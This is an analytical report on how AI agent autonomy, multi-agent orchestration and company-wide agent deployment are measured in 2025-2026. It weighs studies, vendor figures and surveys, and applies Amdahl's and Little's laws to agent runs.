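Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what people delegate instead of how long the agent runs. Researchers analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, again without reading individual transcripts. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

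On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The share of decisions is closer to the ordinary meaning of autonomy than turn length is, because waiting for a test to finish lengthens a turn but involves no decisions. These percentages depend on which decisions a model classified as meaningful.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

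Claude also took more actions per prompt for users who understood the subject. A prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. However, experts may bring different work. After Anthropic controlled for task type and value, month, user occupation and model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a raw gap of 140%. Subject knowledge still seems to go with more delegation, but other factors explain most of the raw gap.

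These averages pool seven months of data, so they don't show whether people handed over more decisions over time. During those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Any trend in actions per prompt would therefore need to be corrected for changes in the mix of tasks as well as the mix of users.

More importantly, the study leaves out sessions in which a script or another program starts Claude Code and no user takes part. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity and that it still needs a way to measure them. The February turn lengths also cover only interactive sessions. The best data on independence therefore exclude many of the agents that run with the least supervision. If companies move work from interactive sessions to automated ones, autonomy could rise sharply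 without changing either study's figures.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Jellyfish Research's usage records from companies using Claude Code show a similar distribution with a longer tail. The median length is 1 minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. The median is almost meaningless because Jellyfish's formula adds a minute to every turn, making one minute the shortest possible result. Jellyfish calls these figures session lengths in one place and turn lengths in another.

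The 94 minutes is probably close to an extrapolation of Anthropic's trend only by coincidence. If the tail had kept doubling every 118 days from 45 minutes in early January, it would have reached about 86 minutes in late April, when Jellyfish measured around 90 for turns using Claude Opus 4.7. But Jellyfish's figure for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes for two months, when the same rate implies growth of over 40%. Different customers and a different definition of a turn are enough to explain Jellyfish's higher level.

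In some of those long turns, the agent did little work. In a small sample, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output.

Jellyfish also measured supervision, defined as the share of a turn during which a person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Turn length itself explains part of this gap. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one, so a long turn will nearly always count as lightly supervised.

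Outside software, people seem to give agents less independence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

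Builders reported that they deliberately limit agents' independence because reliability is their main problem. A coding agent can run tests that reveal a faulty change within minutes, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Usage data that comes mostly from programmers may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly other professions will give agents more independence.

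The survey ran from July to October 2025, so its percentages are old for this field. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events about agents. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from OpenAI's Codex. It uses a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to the use of their data for training. A model estimated how long an experienced person would need to complete each request. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

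Errors in the time estimates probably don't explain the trend. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they differed by a factor of two to three on average. The eight-hour threshold might really correspond to three hours or twenty, but the share of users above it would still have grown greatly.

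Counting users who sent "at least one" large request is a bigger complication, because someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one. If every request were equally likely to be that large, the average user would have had to send about 14 times as many requests in May as in December to produce the whole rise. Heavier use could explain some of the rise, but people were very likely also asking for bigger pieces of work. Large requests don't prove that agents worked independently, since a user can assign a day's work and approve every command along the way.

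### Grading autonomy in levels

Some researchers grade the whole arrangement between people and AI agents rather than counting events. Anthropic cites a scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) with five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Dumas and colleagues place each business process in a triangle whose corners represent work done entirely by people, by fixed rules and by AI agents. A process moves towards the AI agents' corner as agents carry out more of its activities.

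Graded levels can capture arrangements that turn length misses. An agent that runs unattended every hour to fix bugs has only short turns, but its user is close to an observer. However, levels are coarse. A programmer who goes from checking every edit to checking one in three has changed a great deal but may stay at the same level. The same person may also watch one agent closely while ignoring another.

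In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an agent's code by the impact it allows the agent to have and the oversight it provides for. They demonstrated the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for agents. Evaluators don't have to run the agent, which makes the method cheaper and less risky than run-time tests, according to the paper's later version. But the score reflects what the code permits, so code that requires approval before every payment earns credit for oversight even if the person responsible approves them all without reading the requests.

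In January 2026, Anthropic began rating autonomy in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Claude's chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in the mix of things they produced. The typical blog post took 13 back-and-forth rounds in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

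It isn't clear how large a difference of 0.37 points is, because nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 on the scale equals the step from 3 to 4. The scale is therefore better for ranking than for measuring growth. The June report compares products and kinds of output but does not track autonomy over time. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the index since 26 June, so it has no data on whether delegation changed in late 2026.

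### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February study that there is a significant deployment overhang. Its main argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. If capability set the limit, they should have jumped whenever a better model came out. The smooth growth suggests that users were gradually discovering what existing models could already do.

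Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Neither argument is strong by itself. People switch to a new model at different times, which can smooth out the effect of a release, and later releases do seem to have affected turn length. When Opus 4.7 arrived, Jellyfish Research saw the model's 99.9th-percentile turn length spike above 150 minutes before settling near 90. According to the staff figures, people stepped in less as results improved, but this would also happen if users kept pace with better models and left no capacity unused. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need to identify interventions that turned out to be unnecessary.

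A common objection is that the 99.9th percentile describes very unusual users. At four turns per session, a one-in-a-thousand turn would occur once in 250 sessions if such turns were evenly spread, but they probably come disproportionately from a small group of users. Anthropic defends its choice by arguing that the longest turns reflect the most ambitious uses and indicate where autonomy is heading. These turns are a sensible place to look for what is newly possible, but they don't show whether ordinary users will follow, and there was no sign in the lower percentiles that ordinary users had begun to.

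The gap might also reflect reasonable caution. A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and users who have to fix those failures will want to step in much earlier. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic, where staff presumably trust the models as much as anyone does. If reliability and attention are holding people back, growing familiarity with agents won't close the gap without better models or easier ways to check their work.

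The comparison between products may be the strongest support for an overhang. Even among conversations that used Claude's Sonnet models, Anthropic found 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. If a model can write a blog post from one prompt in Claude Code, people who spend 13 rounds on one in chat may be supervising more than they need to. But the extra rounds may also improve the post, and the index doesn't compare quality. Researchers could test this directly by loosening the approval settings for a random group of users and checking whether their results got worse.

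## How many steps and agents work on one task

ccm-design-engineer's *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program together, using a model from February 2026. By September, OpenAI had run about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. This increase is weak evidence that the work became harder or more valuable, because the number of agents mostly doesn't track either.

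### Four ways to organise a job

In a fixed workflow, people choose the steps in advance. Siemens uses two agents to sort its sales leads, according to Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026). One corresponds with the potential customer, and the other gathers missing data, applies the company's rules and routes the lead. A difficult lead gets the same two agents as an easy one, so the number of agents changes only when somebody redesigns the process.

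A single agent working in a loop takes more or fewer steps depending on the task, and everything it learns stays in one history. Using a lead agent with subagents keeps each history shorter, but the other agents don't receive anything a subagent leaves out of its summary.

A task graph records the pieces of a job and how they depend on each other, and agents take any piece whose dependencies are done. Researchers at DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped build one called Prove2Me for formalising mathematics, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents can look up which pieces still need a proof. The graph thus replaces part of a lead agent's work, and its record stays complete when an agent's history fills up.

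Real systems mix these designs. For example, a lead agent may build a task graph and assign the pieces to other agents, any of which may work in an ordinary loop.

### What to count

Suppose a lead agent spends 10 minutes planning a market report. It then starts three subagents, which research for 30, 40 and 50 minutes. When they finish, the lead agent spends 20 minutes combining their findings. The total is 150 agent-minutes, excluding the time the lead agent spends waiting. The longest chain of dependent steps is the planning, the slowest piece of research and the combining of findings, which together take 80 minutes.

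**average parallelism = total agent time / longest chain of dependent steps = 150 / 80 ≈ 1.9**

Four agents took part, but on average fewer than two had useful work to do. The company can't finish the job in under 80 minutes just by adding agents. It would have to divide the job differently or speed up one of those three steps. The parallelism rate in *SwarmBench* leaves out the lead agent, so it would be lower than this average, at 1.5 if each minute counts as a step.

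Anyone with the logs could track four measures over time:

| Measure | In the market report | What can raise it for no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 90 (invented) | Retries, or tools that do less per call |
| Subagents started | 3 | Two subagents running the same search |
| Levels of delegation | 1 | A subagent that passes its whole assignment on |
| Average parallelism | 1.9 | Duplicated work running side by side |

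Average parallelism is the best of these measures because it accounts for how the job's steps depend on each other, but it's easy to inflate. If a fourth subagent repeats the 50-minute search, total agent time rises to 200 minutes and average parallelism rises to 2.5, but the report doesn't improve.

Measuring overhead would help expose this sort of waste. *The Orchestration Gap* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines coordination overhead as the share of total effort that goes on coordination, *C* = *T*(coordination) / *T*(total). The definition is meant for industries such as construction and healthcare, but it also works for agents. In the market report, overhead is at most 30/150, or 20%, which counts all of the planning and combining as coordination. It is hard to decide how much of that work to count, because combining the findings is also part of writing the report.

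### How errors compound

Long chains of steps are fragile. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, nobody checks its work, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is

**0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37**

An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step has a 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 probability of completing a 100-step task. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step lengthens the job an agent can finish half the time from about 69 steps to about 693, even though the difference looks trivial on a benchmark.

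Checking an agent's work can reduce errors as much as using a better model. If tests catch nine mistakes in ten and the agent repairs those, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. This is one reason agents spread first in programming, where tests are easy to run.

This calculation oversimplifies how real agents fail. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Some tasks are probably much harder for a given model than others of the same length, so failures cluster in those tasks.

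Formal mathematics is close to the best case for long chains of steps. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026 contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If agents had proved each one with 99.9% reliability and no checks, the chance that all of them were correct would have been about one in seven trillion. Lean, the language the agents used, rejects any faulty proof, so the agent has to try again and later steps don't build on the error.

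But Lean can't check whether a statement is worth trying to prove, and agents can waste days on a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, describes agents reviewing each other's statements for this reason. On the last day, a reviewer argued one case of a false lemma instead of computing it, and so passed the lemma. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof.

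### How much time extra agents save

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate the benefit of extra processors, applies equally well to agents. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *N* agents divide the rest perfectly,

**speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)**

With a tenth of the job in sequence and 100 agents, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2.

| Share done in sequence | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Unlimited agents |
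|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 is nearly pointless in the top row but well worth considering in the bottom row. A company that uses ten times as many agents may therefore have found work that is easier to divide among them, or it may just be wasting money.

Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose each agent adds coordination time equal to 0.1% of the original job, for example because a lead agent has to read its summary. The job then takes 0.1 + 0.9/*N* + 0.001*N* of the time one agent would need. The fastest team has 30 agents and is 6.3 times as fast as a single agent. With 100 agents the speed-up falls to 4.8, and a team of 1,000 is slower than a single agent.

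Good orchestration can reduce the share of a job that must be done in sequence. On Prove2Me, an agent can prove a theorem from smaller statements that nobody has proved yet. By day nine of the Fermat run, all 16 steps of one part of the argument were in place, but they depended on a single result that was still unproved. Agents had worked on both levels at the same time. When they proved the last open statement on day 11, the platform marked a chain of theorems as proved within seconds, up to and including Fermat's Last Theorem. Programmers do something similar when they agree on how two components will connect before writing either.

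### What vendors' growth figures count

The two best-known growth figures for orchestration come from companies that sell agent software. Salesforce reports that the average number of skills per agent on its platform rose from two at the beginning of 2025 to six at the end, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. A skill is a task such as looking up a record or answering a customer's question.

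Those are the skills an agent can use, not the steps it takes on a task. Retail agents averaged only one or two actions for most of the year, but retailers expand their agents' skills for the holidays, when the average retail agent had nine. Because the measurements stop at the end of the year, some of the rise to six could be seasonal.

Salesforce included only businesses that had agents in production every month from February 2025 to April 2026. This keeps new customers from distorting the averages, but it also excludes every business that tried agents and gave up.

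Another Salesforce figure, the ratio of actions to words generated, is growing by 15% a month and so doubles about every five months. But the ratio would also double if agents took the same number of actions and their replies became half as long.

Salesforce also publishes monthly figures on the share of agents' activity outside their main area, such as a customer service agent pulling up sales records. The share stayed near 1% for most of 2025, then rose from 1.1% in December to 5.9% in April 2026. Working across several systems is closer to what people mean by orchestration than having a long list of skills. But the share is still small, and a single new product feature could account for the rise.

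*State of AI Agents* (2026), from the data and AI software company Databricks, reports that use of multi-agent systems grew 327% in four months. That is a 4.3-fold increase, with a doubling time of under two months. But Databricks launched Supervisor Agent, its tool for coordinating several agents, in July 2025, and the data end in October. The growth therefore appears to start from the product's first month on sale, when almost any successful product would show a huge percentage increase because its base is so small.

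Databricks counts active customers but gives no absolute numbers, so growth from 50 customers to 214 would give the same percentage as growth from 5,000 to 21,350. A customer running one two-agent workflow counts the same as one running thousands of large ones, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents work on a task. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) attributes the growth to the rapid introduction of orchestration features and notes that the data don't represent businesses in general. The figure is decent evidence that customers wanted the new tool, since Supervisor Agent made up 37% of usage of Databricks' agent-building products by October.

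Product limits have risen too. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams, added to Claude Code in February 2026, in which a lead agent delegates to several others working in parallel. Orfloat, a company that used a later feature on its own website, describes scripts that can run hundreds of agents. Higher limits don't mean that anyone has come near them, and the typical Claude Code prompt in Anthropic's data up to April 2026 still led to only about ten actions.

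### The large runs of 2026

The biggest published runs are nearly all in mathematics. For the August run on Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used dozens of agents for 11 days. The agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. The effort succeeded only after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me. Humans wrote no mathematics, but a researcher occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

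The company Axiom then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. People also supplied the first version of the plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint they gave the agents and a 100-milestone map of the proof.

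Other runs used far more agents for less time. OpenAI used about 10,000 concurrent agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. Formalising the solution took another 17 hours. Anthropic used about 950 agents for 21 hours to search DNA databases, a run CNN covered in October.

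In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repeat of the Fermat proof that took one lead agent and 999 helpers 28.7 hours. This time the agents had only general-purpose tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them.

Multiplying agents by elapsed time gives an upper limit on the work in each run, because some agents will have been idle or started late. For the DNA search, 950 agents × 21 hours is 19,950 agent-hours, or 2.3 agent-years of 8,760 hours. The ranges in the table are based on reading "dozens" as 24 to 99.

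| Run | Agents | Elapsed time | Agent-years, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | dozens | 11 days | 0.7 to 3 |
| DNA search | about 950 | 21 hours | 2.3 |
| Navier–Stokes, without formalisation | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 100 |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 1.6 to 6.5 |
| Fermat repeat | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 3.3 |

Apart from the Navier–Stokes run, these runs are all roughly the same size, even though the number of agents varies by a factor of ten or more. The 950 agents may well have done less work than Axiom's dozens.

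The two Fermat runs are a poor test of Amdahl's law because too much changed besides the number of agents. The repeat used somewhere between 10 and 42 times as many agents and finished about nine times sooner, but it also used a newer model, and Anthropic gave its agents 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The lemmas alone could have saved them a large part of the work.

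These runs are also a poor guide to what agents do in general. Mathematics allows a nearly perfect check on every step, and companies publicise the runs that succeed and mention failures only in passing. For example, before Anthropic gave each agent a separate virtual machine, more than half of its 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

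### When more agents help

To find out whether extra agents are worth having, researchers need to give one agent and a team the same task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping tools and token budgets the same. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than the single agent. The study used 2025 models, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, but the steps in the planning task would still depend on each other with newer models.

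Communication matters as much as the kind of task. In CooperBench, two-agent teams passed 31 of 50 pairs of tasks. They passed 20 without a shared task list and 15 without a shared scratchpad for notes, both worse than a single agent. They passed 35 with their communication protocol turned off, but a difference of four in 50 could easily be chance. Anthropic's early Fermat attempts failed in much the same way on a larger scale.

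The Decoder reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, had its old and new agent swarms write database software and scored the results on millions of queries with known answers. In one pair of runs, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's total. But the old swarm was badly coordinated. Its effort was largely wasted, and its changes clashed with each other more than 70,000 times. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73 and 85% across four configurations, compared with 11 to 77% for the old one. Activity was therefore a misleading measure of orchestration in this test.

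More structure doesn't always help. According to notes by d3dev on an earlier Cursor project with hundreds of agents, results improved when Cursor removed the "integrator" role. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a plausible explanation of when teams work. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, but do badly as long-lived equals with their own goals and nobody in charge.

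Orchestrators may also perform worse when they have more agents to choose from. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, simulated business software in which an orchestrator had to find the right specialist agents. On simple requests, which needed one to three specialists, it gave 91 to 96% of the expected answer when fewer than ten were available and 36 to 54% when 200 were available. The requests differed between the two settings, so the larger choice may not fully explain the drop, but a company that keeps adding agents to its catalogue should check for this effect.

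The same experiment compared a task graph drawn up in advance with a loop that decides as it goes. With 200 specialists, the loop did better on complex requests (82% to 73%) and much better when a specialist returned an incomplete answer (59% to 32%). The two tied on requests that split neatly into parallel parts. The result shows that a more elaborate plan can be a disadvantage when the plan goes wrong, though Dhanyamraju and colleagues caution that their two systems also differed in other ways. Both systems could call many agents, so the result doesn't show whether one agent would have been enough.

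Parallel setups clearly did better in two other tests. On a JavaScript benchmark run by seconds0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.8% with a parallel workflow, up from 88.9% without it, and used a quarter of the output tokens, although the parallel version also ran at maximum effort. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, a vendor's test of its own product, had several models attempt each task in parallel and one of them merge the results. Together they solved 14 of 21 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Fable 5 alone. The total cost was 36% higher, but the cost per solved task was 12% lower.

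LiteLLM's result came from redundancy, since every model attempted the whole task. Redundancy is often a sensible way to improve reliability, but it raises the number of agents per task without making the work more complex. An analyst who saw only the agent count couldn't distinguish it from division of labour.

### Agent count as a measure of progress

Models now make some of the decisions about how many agents to use, which makes agent counts harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, says that sessions may start more subagents than the task needs, and includes advice on setting expectations for subagents. If a new model starts subagents more readily, agents per task will rise in every product that uses it, even if customers ask for the same work. If developers then follow the advice, the count will fall, which would be an improvement.

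The two Fermat runs, three months apart on the same theorem, show that agent count can rise sharply while other measures of activity fall. The number of agents rose at least tenfold, while output tokens fell by two thirds, to about two billion, and the proof shrank to a seventh of its original length. Even if the first run used 99 agents, it produced about 230,000 tokens per agent-hour, compared with 70,000 in the repeat. Many of the 999 helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for an assignment or for Lean to check a file.

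Agent count is therefore a reasonable measure of how many agents a company can keep running on one job, but not a sound measure of progress on its own. Keeping 100 agents running was once an engineering obstacle, and evidently even 1,000 no longer is. A better way to track progress would be to give the same jobs to a single agent and to a team every few months, with the same model and budget, and publish the success rate, elapsed time and cost of each. If teams' advantage over single agents grew on jobs that don't divide easily, that would be good evidence that orchestration itself was improving.

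## How many agents companies have running

Counting the agents on one job is fairly easy, because somebody starts them together for one purpose. Counting a whole company's agents is harder, because people use "number of agents" to mean at least four things. Take an invented insurer with 2,000 employees:

| Meaning | What it counts | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Configured | Agents that somebody has set up, including drafts and abandoned trials | 900 |
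| Registered | Agents listed in the company's central registry | 600 |
| Active in a period | Agents that did at least one task in the past month | 150 |
| Running at one moment | Agents at work right now | about 5 |

The insurer could truthfully report any of these, although the first is 180 times the last. Only the last is deployment density.

The numbers lower in the table aren't always smaller. One registered customer service agent can hold 300 conversations at once, which counts as 300 running agents. A programmer's laptop may run agents that the IT department has never listed, and a subagent that exists for three minutes may never appear in a registry.

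### From starts to agents running

Hardly anyone counts running agents directly, but they are easy to calculate from two quantities that software logs anyway. The formula is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961 for queues of customers:

**average number running = start rate × average duration**

Drawing each run in a day as a horizontal line, with its length equal to the run's duration, shows why it holds. The total length of the lines is the number of runs times their average duration. Dividing that by the length of the day gives the average number of runs in progress at once, regardless of when the runs start or how much their durations vary.

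The insurer's agents make 5,000 runs a day that last 90 seconds on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average number running is 5,000 × 90 / 86,400, or about 5. For a service with a million runs a day, duration makes a huge difference:

**1,000,000 × 45 seconds / 86,400 seconds ≈ 520 running**

**1,000,000 × 45 minutes / 1,440 minutes = 31,250 running**

These durations are close to the median and the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns in Anthropic's February study, but the formula uses the average. Suppose 95% of the million runs last 45 seconds and the other 5% last 45 minutes. The median is still 45 seconds, but the average is about 178 seconds, so about 2,060 agents are running at once. Three quarters of those are long runs. A modest change in the tail of the distribution can therefore quadruple a company's density while the median run stays the same.

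The law only works if the measuring period is much longer than the runs. When Anthropic's agents spent 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem, a log of the second day alone might have shown almost no starts while dozens of agents were working.

### Counts from Microsoft, Salesforce and McKinsey

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, by 17 November 2026. Some of these agents may have existed before the product launched in May. When a customer connects another supplier's platform, such as Salesforce's or Databricks', Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into its registry. Microsoft is also adding ways to find agents on employees' own devices. The total therefore rises when the registry covers more existing agents, as well as when people build new ones.

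A registration count is also very weak evidence of density. If each of the 50 million agents ran once a day, an average of about 26,000 would be running at any moment with 45-second runs, and about 1.6 million with 45-minute runs. If nine in ten agents are dormant, both figures fall by 90%. Microsoft could narrow this range considerably, because Agent 365 records what agents did on some of the connected platforms.

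*Enterprise AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with simple, low-code tools, according to Microsoft usage data from November 2025. This figure doesn't measure how many agents those companies had running. The same article puts the share of organisations with agents at production scale at 10 to 26%, depending on the survey and the industry.

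Salesforce now reports how many tasks its agents and AI features handle in a quarter. They handled 7.2 billion from August to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That is about 906 tasks a second. By Little's law, about 4,500 tasks are in progress at any moment if a task takes 5 seconds on average, and about 54,000 if it takes a minute. Some of these tasks come from AI features that may not be agents.

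The comparable figure for the previous quarter was 4 billion, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. But Salesforce recalibrated that earlier figure, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). This was probably right if the company had changed how it counts tasks, but totals published before the change may not be comparable with later ones. Two quarters are also too few to establish a trend.

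Salesforce has also changed its headline figure. A year earlier, the figure for Agentforce, its agent platform, was 9,500 paid deals, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Salesforce then published Agentforce revenue for four quarters and stopped in December 2026, although Faisal notes that revenue had still been rising. Deals, revenue and tasks are all reasonable measures, but an analyst can't combine them into one curve.

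The best-known ratio of agents to people comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which had 25,000 agents and 40,000 staff in early 2026, or 62.5 agents per 100 employees. This ratio is better evidence of how many agents McKinsey has set up than of how much work they do. If each agent did one 45-minute job a day, about 780 would be running at any given time, on average, or roughly two per 100 employees.

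### Why surveys disagree

Most surveys ask whether a company uses agents at all. Even on that simpler question, published answers from 2025 range from 11% to 81%.

The best-known low figure comes from the research firm Gartner, whose *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents. The figure dates from May and June 2025, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives, in every region and in companies of all sizes.

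In those two months, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business applications, and 75% said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. In a survey of marketing technology leaders that Gartner (2025) published that October, 81% said they were piloting agents or had implemented them. In PwC's 2025 survey of about 300 US executives, 79% said their companies were already adopting agents. Deloitte's 2025 survey found that 11% of organisations had agents in production.

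| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | technology leaders | agents in production | 11% |
| Gartner, CIO survey | 2,501 technology executives | deployed | 17% |
| Gartner, applications | 360 IT application leaders | piloting, deploying or deployed | 75% |
| PwC | about 300 US executives | company is adopting agents | 79% |
| Gartner, marketing | marketing technology leaders | piloting or implemented | 81% |

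Differences in question wording probably explain most of the spread. The two lowest figures count only agents in real use, while the three highest also count companies that are trying agents out or starting to adopt them. An executive whose company has one pilot in one department can answer yes to PwC's question. The figures also depend on how autonomous the agents must be. In the survey that gave 75%, just 15% of respondents were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

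The samples also differ. The 360 application managers all worked at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees, while the CIO survey included smaller ones. Larger organisations can more easily afford pilots. Marketing was an early use for AI, so marketing technology leaders are likely to be ahead of the average company in using it.

Vendors often relabel chatbots and assistants as agents, a practice called "agent washing", and survey respondents who accept the label will report too many agents. CIOs may report too few if they don't know about agents that staff set up without the IT department. A larger sample would not easily correct either error.

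### The same survey a year later

Gartner's CIO survey is the closest thing to a repeated measurement. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that 37% of respondents had deployed agents. *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) gives the sample as 2,002 CIOs and technology executives.

If both samples were random, their margins of error would be about 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise of 20 points. Some of the rise could be because the surveys may have reached different companies, or because executives changed their idea of what an agent is, having probably heard much more about agents from vendors by 2026. Adoption very likely still rose a great deal, since these changes would have to be very large to explain a figure that more than doubled.

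Companies adopted agents more slowly between the two editions than they had planned. In mid-2025, 64% of respondents planned to deploy agents within 24 months, including 42% within 12. If everyone had kept to schedule, adoption would have risen from 17% to 59% by mid-2026. It reached 37%, so slightly less than half of the planned increase took place. In the newer edition, another 34% plan to deploy agents within 12 months, which would bring the total to 71%. If the same proportion as before miss their schedule, adoption would reach only about 53%.

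Even well-run adoption surveys are a poor guide to density. A company is included in the 37% once it deploys its first agent, and it counts the same if it later runs a thousand. The share also can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, even if the number of agents each company runs is growing faster than ever.

### Three forecasts and how they stand

Gartner is also responsible for three widely quoted forecasts about agents. Its press releases give little or no explanation of how it produced them.

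In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Later in the same press release, the forecast is "up to 40%", which would be correct even if the share were only 10%. Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The August forecast is higher and two years sooner, which is a large revision for two months, although the two definitions may differ.

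The forecast is still hard to score, with less than a month until its deadline. Scoring it would require a list of enterprise applications and a rule for deciding which features are agents. Both choices could change the result greatly, since software companies have a strong incentive to call a feature an agent. Gartner's own surveys don't settle the question, because they measure how many organisations deploy agents, and a company may never switch on an agent built into its software.

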